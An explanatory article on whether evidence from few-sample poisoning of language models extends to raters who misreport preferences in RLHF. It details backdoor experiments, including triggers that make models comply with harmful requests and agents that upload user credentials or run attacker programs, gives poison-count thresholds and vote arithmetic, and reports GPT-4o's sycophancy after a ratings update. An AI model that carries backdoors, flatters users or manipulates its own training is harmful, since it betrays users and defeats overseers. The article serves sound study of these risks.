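# Does evidence from data poisoning apply to people who misreport their preferences to a shared AI?

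## Shared models, ratings and the limit on any one person's influence

Companies that build chatbots usually train one large model and provide it to all their users. The training material comes from people who write web pages, contractors who are paid to judge the model's answers, and users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A shared model is one that learns from many people's input and is then used by all of them. Anyone who can change its behaviour therefore changes it for strangers too.

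One person might try to influence a shared model by posting documents on the public web that contain a secret phrase followed by gibberish, so that a model trained on them will produce gibberish whenever somebody types the phrase. Another person, who prefers blunt answers, might always rate them far higher than they really believe the answers deserve, hoping to make the model blunter. Planted documents have been studied in experiments. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 were enough in models of every size they tried, all trained on billions of words. Exaggerated ratings have had less study, and Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described the problem as largely unaddressed. The question is whether the evidence about planted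 documents also suggests that a few hundred dishonest ratings could change a model's manners or politics.

### From ratings to behaviour

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, mostly from the public web, and then adjust it with smaller sets of examples and ratings. The main method for using ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) still calls RLHF the standard approach for the leading models.

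Typically a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers assume that each answer has a hidden score r, and that a rater picks answer A over answer B with probability

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

In this formula, called Bradley-Terry, the odds depend only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give even odds, while A has a 73% chance of being chosen if it scores 1 point higher and a 95% chance if it scores 3 points higher. Developers then fit a second network, the reward model, so that its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. In the reinforcement learning step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

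Under the formula, a rater who can only pick one of two answers exaggerates by picking their favorite more often than their real preference implies. Someone with a mild preference for blunt answers, such as a gap of 0.5, would honestly pick the blunt one about 62 times in 100. If they pick it 95 times, the fitted gap is about 3, roughly six times the real one, though any single choice could be honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues model misreporting this way, with choices that follow the Bradley-Terry formula but use invented preferences in place of the real ones. In their set-up, the rater doesn't control which prompts and answers appear.

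Two newer methods shorten the procedure. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the picked answer relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single answers rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down instead of pairs, and raises or lowers each answer's probability relative to a frozen copy of the model. With any of these methods, raters will disagree and training has to compromise among them. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, argue that the training objective therefore acts as a voting rule, even if nobody chose it as one.

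In a deployed product, user ratings are one of several training signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with many reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, using a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people and validated their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new signal, had together weakened the main reward signal. It does not mention dishonest users. Ordinary ratings evidently do affect the finished model, and the size of their effect depends on the weight a developer gives them as well as on how many people submit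 them.

A rater is anyone whose judgements of a model's answers are used to train it, whether a paid annotator or a user clicking a thumb. Being a rater is different from being a principal, a person whose preferences the shared model ought to serve. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, who wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences and that their annotators worked from their instructions. They also marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. An annotator working on those terms represents someone else's preferences, and an employer checks the work. But *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers are not feasible with ordinary anonymous users. Users are probably also the raters who care most how the model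 behaves, since they have to live with it.

### Poisoning and misreporting

Poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to make a model behave as the attacker wishes. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or feature, called the trigger. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, write that a trigger must be rare in normal use, because a common one would spoil the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. Souly and colleagues consider an attacker who can write a fixed number of training examples however they like, and who wants the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, describes the backdoors as simple and the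 planted behaviours as low-stakes.

A strategic rater has real preferences about the model and reports them falsely when that brings the model closer to what they want. They need not be malicious, and the rater who wants blunt answers may sincerely think that everyone would be better off with them. But Wojtowicz and colleagues note that a person who distorts a shared model in their own favour makes it worse for everyone else who uses it.

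Researchers disagree on whether to group strategic misreporting with data poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues list "label flipping" as a kind of poisoning in which the adversary can change only the labels on training examples, and a rater who picks the answer they like less does the same thing. An and Du discuss strategic feedback and poisoning under one heading. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their work from research on adversarial corruption, which assumes that an adversary controls some fraction of the samples and seeks training methods that are robust to it. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) draws a different distinction. It studies a user who changes their data before giving it to a system with its own interests. In its model, the system takes into account that the data may be slanted and can discount it, whereas in poisoning research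 the system trains directly on whatever data it receives.

A saboteur and a strategic rater can submit identical false ratings, so there is some reason to group them together as a security problem. But the strategic rater has a different stake, because they want particular changes and would dislike others. Often they are also a principal, and then a developer who simply discards their data loses a preference that ought to have counted.

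### Why small influence leaves little reason to lie

An influence bound is a guaranteed limit on how much one contributor's data can change the trained model. It also limits how much that person can gain by lying. If replacing their data with any other data changes the model's behaviour by at most δ, and each unit of change is worth at most L to them, then no lie can gain them more than L × δ.

Take a toy model whose bluntness is the average of its raters' requests, each a number from 0 to 1. Nine raters' requests average 0.5, and a tenth rater would like 0.6. If the tenth asks honestly, the result is 0.51. If they ask for 1, it is 0.55, which they prefer. Now put 9,999 others in place of the nine. The same lie moves the result from 0.50001 to 0.50005. It still works, but it buys a thousandth as much, and a little effort or a small risk of losing one's account would outweigh it. (The example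 depends on the scale having ends. If raters could write any number they pleased, one of them could drag the average anywhere.)

Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010) say informally in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* that people with no influence "might as well be truthful". They trace the idea to earlier work in economics, which used it to show that auctions and markets with many participants come close to efficient outcomes. Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, survey a precise version, in which differential privacy, a strict bound on each person's influence, makes honest reporting optimal to within a small margin.

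A small limit on each person's influence removes most of the reason to lie, but it also removes some of the reason to be careful. Both papers acknowledge that if nothing a person reports makes much difference, honesty has no special advantage either, and a bored rater who clicks at random loses almost nothing. Nissim and colleagues add that misreporting can still be slightly better for a person than honesty, and that the outcome may suffer when people misreport. They propose using a low-influence procedure most of the time and, with a small probability, switching to one that ignores the group's goal and is designed only to give people a reason to report honestly.

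Some systems limit each person's influence by design. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for scoring large numbers of items, such as posts awaiting moderation, and proves that no voter can shift any item's score by more than a small amount that the designer sets. *Tournesol* (2021) describes a platform that collects volunteers' judgements of online videos and follows the principle "one voter, one unit force" so that its most active contributors do not gain uncontrolled influence. The platform's designers thought this made it reasonably resistant to strategic reports, but conceded that the available theorem did not quite cover their case.

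Ordinary RLHF has no comparable guarantee. Developers have instead hoped for a proportional influence bound, meaning that a contributor's influence is at most roughly their share of the data. This seems natural because training minimises the average error over all the examples, so each of N examples has a weight of 1/N, and a person who supplies m of them has a weight of m/N. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) lists this idea among the reasons why training on user feedback has seemed safe, since any single biased or malicious user should have little influence when many people's preferences are pooled.

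Earlier poisoning research similarly assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text. Souly and colleagues cite a study that used 0.1%. Their largest model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so 0.1% would have meant planting 260 million tokens, or well over 100,000 documents of the length they used. In fact, 250 documents were enough, which shows that the proportional bound fails for at least one kind of behaviour.

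A person can have little weight in an average and still have a large effect on the outcome. Pai and Roth give the example of a large crowd choosing between the beach and the mountains, with a rule that sends everyone to whichever place the minority prefers. If mountain-lovers are just in the majority, everyone goes to the beach. A single mountain-lover, though a tiny fraction of the crowd, can then gain a lot by claiming to prefer the beach, because that tips the count and sends everyone to the mountains.

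### Three claims about a few examples

The argument that the poisoning result gives raters a reason to lie depends on three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that a few hundred examples can change a model. The second is that a rater with a few hundred ratings can change it to their liking. The third is that this ability gives the rater a reason to lie.

The claim that a few examples can change *some* behaviour is the weakest of the three. One clear success proves it, and the backdoor experiments provide one. It may be all that matters for an attacker, because someone who only wants to do damage can pick whichever behaviour is easiest to plant, such as a nonsense response to a nonsense phrase.

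A poisoning attacker can choose which behaviour to target, but a strategic rater's preferences fix the target. The claim that a few examples can change a behaviour *the contributor cares about* is therefore stronger than the claim that they can change some behaviour. A person who wants blunter answers wants them on ordinary questions in ordinary words, where thousands of other raters are also judging the model's manner. An experiment with a phrase that nobody else writes does not show whether a few ratings could change the model's behaviour there. However, some people care most about something narrow, such as a local dispute or the reputation of a small firm, on which hardly anyone else submits ratings. For them, the two claims may differ little.

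The final claim, that a person *gains* by submitting such examples, is about incentives. Testing it requires comparing the model that results from the lie with the model that would have resulted from the same person's honest ratings, which a backdoor experiment has no reason to do. In the toy example with ten raters, the exaggerator moved the average by 0.05, but honest ratings would have moved it by 0.01, so the lie added only 0.04. To gain, the rater must also prefer the changed model. Someone who overstates a taste for bluntness may end up with a model that is rude, or blunt on subjects where they wanted tact. However, pressing the wrong thumb button takes no more effort than pressing the right one, so where nobody checks the ratings, even a small gain could be enough to tempt people to lie.

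## What the few-sample poisoning experiments found

The main evidence that a few hundred documents can change a large model comes from experiments that Souly and colleagues published in October 2025. Most of them concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a text. An attack that changed the model's ordinary answers would have counted as a failure, because the attacker needs the backdoor to stay hidden, but most strategic raters want to change those answers.

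### Gibberish after a trigger

Each poisoned document in the main experiment began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger, a short made-up tag, and several hundred tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. A model that learned from such documents would write gibberish whenever the tag appeared in its input. Anthropic suggests that someone could put the tag on a website to make models useless when they read the page. The researchers chose gibberish mostly because it's easy to measure. A model that has only been pretrained can already produce it, whereas testing reliably for insecure code, for example, would require training the model further.

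The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The standard runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models were also trained on far more clean text. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half or double the usual amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data. They trained each combination with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, and repeated everything with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

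To score the attack they used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is, token by token. For a text of T tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) ).

A perplexity of 20 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a fair draw from 20 options. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and took the difference between the two perplexities. They judged that a rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged and the attack had succeeded.

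The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. The table shows the 250-document results for the models trained on the usual amount of data. The shares for the two middle sizes are based on the 250 documents' total of 420,000 tokens, and the perplexities are approximate readings from Anthropic's charts.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
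|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The smallest model had the highest share of poison and the weakest backdoor. With 500 documents the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

Model size and the amount of clean data grew together in this comparison. Larger models learn more from each example, so dilution may have weakened the poison while the extra size made up for it. The runs with half and double the data separate the two effects by varying the amount of clean text while keeping the model the same. In the 600-million-parameter model, this fourfold difference had little effect, and the backdoor appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents with either amount.

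### A change of language and a change of manners

Gibberish is a breakdown of the model's output and might be unusually easy to cause, so Souly and colleagues also planted a more specific behaviour: switching from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, whose developers had published snapshots from throughout its training. In each poisoned text, they replaced the 300 tokens after the trigger with a German translation.

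The researchers varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, almost regardless of how much clean text came between them. Models learn in batches, groups of examples that produce one update each, and when many poisoned examples were packed into the same batch, the model needed somewhat more of them in total. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates containing poison. When every example in a batch was poisoned, the attack reached a high success rate after about four batches of 1,024 examples, or some 4,000 poisoned examples. That held whether Pythia was a quarter, half or almost all of the way through its training. So the figure of 250 doesn't hold even across this one set of experiments.

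Two further measures show how well a backdoor stays hidden. Clean accuracy is the percentage of outputs in which the model behaves normally, here by staying in English, when the input lacks the trigger. Near-trigger accuracy is the same percentage when the input contains a phrase that resembles the trigger. A model that switched to German after any odd Latin phrase would have high clean accuracy and low near-trigger accuracy. In the Pythia experiments, clean accuracy stayed high, but near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat after the all-poison batches, then recovered quickly with more clean training.

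Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later training stage that uses less data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on harmless questions with ordinary answers, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions followed by the trigger and a compliant answer. They wanted the model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

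They also fitted a formula to the results. With n examples in total, of which β are poisoned,

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β).

Solving it for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. If the share had been what mattered, the 30 would have become 3,000. (Many other formulas would fit about as well, as the researchers acknowledge, so the exact numbers deserve little trust.)

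But the only clean data that grew a hundredfold was the harmless questions, which have little bearing on how a model should treat a harmful request. The number of refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples, and the refusals came without the trigger. The training set thus contained no opposing data, meaning honest examples that teach the model to do the opposite in the same context. Nobody tried the attack against a hundred honest refusals for every poisoned answer, or against refusals that followed the trigger.

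The last experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that customers can fine-tune through a public service. It needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it would comply with harmful requests, but again the amount of clean data hardly mattered. For the switch to German, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the full set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The learning rate, which the developer sets to control how far each update moves the model, had a much larger effect. In a set of 1,000, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 at the highest learning rate to 90 at the lowest.

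### Harder behaviours and larger thresholds

Souly and colleagues did not test models above 13 billion parameters, or complex behaviours such as harmful actions by an agent (a model that operates software on a user's behalf). They did not put their models through the full training that companies apply after pretraining. They poisoned documents and written answers, but not ratings or preference pairs, which other researchers had poisoned earlier. Every behaviour they planted had a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues on similar grounds that the gibberish result makes poisoning more plausible without proving that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

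Research in 2026 has filled some of these gaps, and the figure of 250 documents has not held up well for agents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which shares two authors with the original study, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent download and run an attacker's program whenever it met a trigger. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then gave them clean fine-tuning, clean preference training with DPO and clean reinforcement learning. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, or roughly half a million documents, the attack's success depended heavily on the trigger. The largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, but on 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols.

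Other runs used fewer poisoned documents. In five runs with 250 documents, covering all three model sizes, the finished agents never ran the command. With 2,500 documents, the highest rate was 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if the agent ran the command in any of 32 attempts. These were single runs, and they don't show whether the models never learned the behaviour or learned it and then lost it, because the behaviour can't be tested in a freshly pretrained model, which can't yet act as an agent.

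It is less clear whether the absolute number of poisoned documents still determines success for such behaviours. Hu and colleagues used 50,000 documents with the rare trigger in models of all three sizes. The 0.6-billion-parameter model, trained on 15 billion tokens, ran the command on 0.6% of prompts. The 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 40 billion, did so on 20.8%, and the 4-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion, on only 0.8%. Larger models were otherwise easier to poison, so dilution might explain the drop at the largest size. But results varied widely between seeds (from 3.8% to 20% for the largest model at the full dose), and one run per model size is too few to tell.

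Fine-tuning experiments give firmer evidence that the absolute number of poisoned examples matters. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to upload the user's credentials while doing the requested work if the date in its instructions was 2026 or later. Across 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data, but it usually worked with about 1,000 or more. Success showed no steady trend as the share of poisoned examples rose. This supports the original finding about number and share, although the threshold was about ten times higher than for the switch to German. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the earlier fine-tuning experiments. In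 *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) also made agents leak confidential data, with over 80% success after a small number of poisoned demonstrations, but they kept the amount of clean data fixed and so could not separate the effect of number from that of share.

### Clean data can help the attacker

Clean examples also helped hide the attack in the *SilentCall* runs, by teaching the model not to misbehave without the trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully poisoned models misbehaved on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

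Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which clean data made a backdoor stronger. In one, they fine-tuned models on requests for the name of a bird. The poisoned requests came from a user called Michael and had obsolete nineteenth-century names as answers. After training on 600 of these alone, the models answered Michael's unrelated questions in the persona of someone from the nineteenth century at most 10% of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 clean examples, in which other users asked the same thing and got modern names, the rate rose to 72% in one model and 77% in another. It stayed low for users with other names. Clean examples of the same task seem to help the model learn to link the persona to the name Michael.

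In a parallel experiment with a hidden tendency to answer in German, the effect vanished when Clarke and colleagues removed the trigger from the poisoned examples. It also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data they added, and unrelated clean data weakened it. Even so, protection evidently depends on more than the amount of honest data, because honest data that never contains the trigger may do nothing against a backdoor, or may sharpen it.

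### What later training removes

Clean training after the poison weakened the backdoors. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the switch to German slowly faded. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they couldn't identify why. In the Llama experiments, they put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, and the backdoor had almost gone after further training on about 100,000 harmless questions.

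Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster. The researchers wrote German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training a company might do. Fifty to 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and a slightly different procedure nearly eliminated it in Pythia. The GPT-3.5-turbo models had learned the backdoor from 90 or 180 poisoned examples, so removing most of it took about as many examples as planting it, or fewer.

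Results from 2026 are mixed on how well later clean training removes backdoors. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning cut the success rate of a backdoor in coding agents from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and that subsequent reinforcement learning mostly left the remainder in place. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean DPO disabled a backdoor from the fine-tuning stage that had worked more than 90% of the time. But Hu and colleagues found that clean DPO barely affected a backdoor from pretraining. The content of the clean data probably matters here, as it did in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but no experiment so far has compared these cases directly.

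Ratings enter near the end of training, so less training follows that could remove their effect. A result about how well pretraining poison persists therefore does not show whether the effect of ratings would last or fade.

### Changes without a trigger

A strategic rater usually wants a change that shows up in ordinary use. The closest pretraining experiment is in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). They imagined an attacker who posts comments across the web praising one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which such comments made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. Then they measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with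 the names swapped. Models trained without the attacker's comments did so a little over half the time.

Before fine-tuning, the poison raised that figure by between 3 and 21 percentage points. The absolute amount of poison appears to matter more than its share here as well. Multiplying each share by the number of training tokens shows that the 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens at the 0.01% rate, and the 709-million-parameter model on about 284,000 at the 0.001% rate. The larger model's preference shifted slightly more, by 11.1 points compared with 9.5, even though its share of poison was a tenth as large. This is suggestive at best, because the match is looser for some other pairs of models and larger models may learn more from each comment. Still, it counts against the idea that the absolute amount matters only when there is a trigger.

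Clean fine-tuning then removed most of the shift, leaving 1 to 3 points in the two largest models even at the highest dose. The lowest dose for the largest model was some 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length that Graf and colleagues used, which is a lot of writing for a couple of points. It's also unclear how much honest text comparing these companies the models' training data contained. If there was little, the experiment is closer to a rater promoting a narrow cause, such as the reputation of a small firm, than to one trying to change something general, such as how blunt the AI is.

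The original experiments inserted poisoned documents directly into the training data, whereas someone posting comments would also have to get them included. Graf and colleagues estimate that a comment aimed at a random web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the final data, accounting for pages without comment sections and developers' filters. At that rate, placing 250 poisoned documents would take about 190,000 attempts, which is feasible only with automated posting.

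General damage to a model is another change that needs no trigger, though few raters would want it. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity grew smoothly with ε, approximately following the power law C × ε^a, where C and a depended on the model's size and training length. Each comparison kept the total amount of text fixed, so the share and the absolute amount of corrupted text rose together, and the fit can't show which was responsible.

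### The claim that fails

Souly and colleagues refute the claim that a small share of the data guarantees a small influence on everything the model does. Under a proportional bound on influence, a contributor who supplies a share s of the data could change any behaviour by at most c × s, for some constant c. If the change from readable text to gibberish counts as 1, c would have to be at least about 29,000 for the 600-million-parameter model, where 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens, and at least 625,000 for the 13-billion-parameter model. The required constant grows almost in proportion to the training data, so no single value can work for models of every size if the trend continues. Even with the smallest of these values, the bound is far too loose to be reassuring.

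A person's influence might still be roughly proportional to their share of the training data for behaviours on which many other people supply examples, such as the model's tone in everyday answers. None of the trigger experiments tested a behaviour of that kind. They also don't show whether a few hundred ratings could have the same effect, or whether a rater would benefit. Because the models were trained in the standard way, the finding doesn't rule out a training method that limits each person's influence by design, as differential privacy does.

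## Why a rare trigger needs few examples and a common behaviour needs many

Only the attacker writes the secret trigger, so the training data contains no honest examples of how a model should respond to it. But someone who wants to change the answers to everyday questions has to outweigh all the other raters. The number of dishonest examples needed therefore depends mainly on the amount of opposing data, and only indirectly on the size of the whole dataset.

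### Outvoting honest raters

The Bradley-Terry formula allows a simple calculation. Suppose raters compare a blunt answer, A, with a gentle one, B, in one particular context, such as everyday requests for advice. There are N_c honest comparisons in that context, and a share p of them favour A. If a dishonest rater adds k votes for A, the score gap that best fits all the votes is

r(A) − r(B) = ln( (p × N_c + k) / ((1 − p) × N_c) ),

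which is the logarithm of the votes for A divided by the votes for B. The two answers tie when the counts are equal, and that takes

k = (1 − 2p) × N_c

added votes. If 30% of the honest votes favour A, a tie takes 4,000 added votes when there are 10,000 honest comparisons, and 4 when there are 10. The size of the whole dataset does not enter. The ten comparisons could belong to a set of a thousand or of a hundred million, and four votes would produce a tie in either case.

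The difference is just as large if the number of dishonest votes stays fixed. Adding 250 dishonest votes to the context with 10,000 honest votes raises the blunt answer's share from 30% to just under 32%. Adding 250 to the context with 10 honest votes raises it to 97%.

Dataset size does matter indirectly for common behaviours. If everyday advice always makes up a tenth of the comparisons, doubling the dataset doubles N_c and the number of votes needed for a tie. Then the proportional influence bound roughly holds, as developers had hoped. The bound fails in contexts that stay rare as the dataset grows, and a secret trigger is the extreme case because its N_c is zero.

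The calculation assumes that contexts do not affect one another, but a reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, so ratings of advice about money can also change its scores for advice about health. Honest ratings in related contexts may therefore weaken a dishonest rater's influence, and dishonest ratings may affect answers that the rater never rated.

It also assumes that the dishonest votes are added to the honest ones. Flipping a vote is twice as effective as adding one, because it takes a vote from B and gives it to A. A tie would then take only 2,000 flips in the large context and 2 in the small one. A strategic rater who would otherwise have rated honestly flips a vote only when their honest choice would have been B.

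A tie only removes the reward for being gentle, so a model trained on tied scores would keep whatever habits it already had. To make the fitted formula favour the blunt answer 73% of the time, the rater would have to add about 16,000 votes in the large context and 16 in the small one.

### When there is no opposing data

The formula doesn't work in a context with no honest votes. A single vote for A then makes the best-fitting gap infinite, because a larger gap always makes that recorded choice more probable. In practice, the gap stays finite, for example because developers stop training early or penalize large weights to limit the effect of a few examples.

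Suppose the penalty applies directly to the gap, g, and has strength λ. Training on k votes for A then minimises

k × ln(1 + e^(−g)) + (λ/2) × g².

The first part shrinks as the gap grows, while the penalty increases. They balance when

k = λ × g × (1 + e^g).

The table shows this case alongside the two earlier ones. The last row uses λ = 1, and the other rows have no penalty.

| Honest comparisons in the context | Added votes for a tie | For a 73% preference for A | For a 95% preference for A |
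|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,000 | about 16,000 | about 130,000 |
| 10 | 4 | about 16 | about 130 |
| None | 0 | about 4 | about 59 |

The last row is the same for any dataset size only because the expression above sums the errors on the examples. Many training programs instead minimise the *average* error over all N examples. A penalty of strength λ on the average is equivalent to one of strength λ × N on the sum, so the effective penalty and the number of votes needed both grow in proportion to N. A trigger then requires a constant share of the data. With λ at 0.00001, for example, a 73% preference would take about 4 votes in a dataset of 100,000 examples but about 370 in one of 10 million.

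So a fixed number of examples may not be enough even when there is no opposing data. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents sufficed at every model size they tried, which is what a fixed penalty would produce. But training a large language model doesn't reach the exact minimum of either expression, and the constant number could have other causes. Each poisoned example might change the weights by a similar amount however much unrelated text the model reads, or larger models might learn more from each example. The toy calculation makes the finding less surprising but doesn't predict the figure of 250.

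### Directions that clean data does not use

Theorists have studied a geometric version of the same idea. They represent each training example as a point in a space with many dimensions, and a trigger shifts that point in some direction. If clean examples hardly vary in that direction, they provide little information about how the model should respond to such a shift, so a few poisoned examples can determine its response.

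The most extreme result is by Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, who proved that one poisoned example can be enough. Their simplest model is a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the results and chooses between two classes according to whether the total is positive or negative. Training minimises

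(1/2) × ‖f‖² + C × (sum of the errors on all examples),

where ‖f‖ is the overall size of the weights and C sets how much the errors count relative to the penalty.

Suppose the attacker knows of a direction that no clean example uses, such as a pixel that is black in every picture. They submit one example of length r in that direction, with the label they want. Clean examples don't affect the weight in that direction, so only the penalty limits it. The poisoned example can raise the weight to as much as C × r, which gives the example a score of C × r². Its error disappears once the score reaches 1, so the backdoor is certain to work if r is greater than 1/√C, however many clean examples there are.

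Peinemann and colleagues also proved that this poisoned classifier treats every clean input exactly as an unpoisoned classifier would. That suits an attacker but doesn't help a strategic rater, unless they can gain indirectly through some feature of the answers that other raters don't value.

Most data varies at least a little in every direction. For that case, the researchers had the attacker choose a direction at random and showed that the attack works, with high probability, if

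r > (1/2) × ( n × τ × R + √( n² × τ² × R² + 4/C ) ).

Here n is the number of clean examples, R is the greatest length any of them can have, and τ limits how closely any of them lines up with the poisoned direction. When τ is zero, the condition reduces to 1/√C, as before. Otherwise the length required of the poisoned example grows roughly in proportion to n, because the proof allows for every clean example counting against it. An attacker who can submit any list of numbers can reach that length by using bigger numbers, but a rater can't make one click a thousand times stronger and would have to supply more clicks.

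These proofs assume that the attacker knows the size of the dataset, the limits on the inputs and outputs, and the training method, but not the individual examples. They also assume that the attacker can use a much stronger trigger on the finished model than in training, and that nobody checks the data for strange examples. The extension to neural networks requires wide layers and training that doesn't move the weights too far from their random starting values. The method adds up the errors, so its penalty stays fixed as the dataset grows. If it averaged them instead, the minimum length in the unused direction would grow with the square root of n, the number of examples.

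Earlier theory kept the poisoned share of the data fixed. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, studied an attacker who adds the same trigger to a given share of the examples and gives them all the same label. They counted an attack as successful if the poisoned model's errors on both clean and triggered inputs fell as quickly with more data as the errors of a model trained on clean data did on clean inputs.

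They found that success depends on the poisoned share, the size and direction of the trigger, and how the clean data is distributed. A trigger works best in the direction where clean examples thin out fastest. For data that follows a bell curve in every direction, this is the direction of least variance, and the square of the trigger's size must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of n. If clean data doesn't vary at all in some direction, even a tiny trigger in that direction succeeds.

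In one simulation, the training data was 100 points in two clusters, and a fifth of the points were poisoned. The backdoor worked best when the trigger pointed at right angles to the line between the clusters, which was also the direction in which the clean points varied least.

Wang and colleagues assume in their proofs that clean examples become steadily rarer away from the centre of their class, and that the poisoned dataset is about as easy to learn from as a clean one. They left open whether an attack could succeed with a share of poisoned examples that shrinks towards zero. Peinemann and colleagues showed that it can, with a single poisoned example, at least for the models and training methods they considered.

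In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) examined a setting closer to modern machine learning, in which the number of dimensions grows with the number of examples. They assumed two classes of data with bell-curve distributions, a fixed poisoned share and a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes. They proved that, for squared error, the attack is most effective when the trigger lies in the direction in which the data vary least. Their experiments with photographs showed the same pattern for logistic error, which Bradley-Terry fitting uses, and for the neural network ResNet-18 with 5% of its training images poisoned.

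Flynn and colleagues also found that strengthening the trigger in the training examples helps the attacker only up to a point. Past that point, the model classifies the poisoned examples so easily that they hardly affect its weights. Wang and colleagues had concluded that a larger trigger is always better, but they used the same trigger during and after training, whereas Flynn and colleagues varied only the trigger in training and kept the later one fixed.

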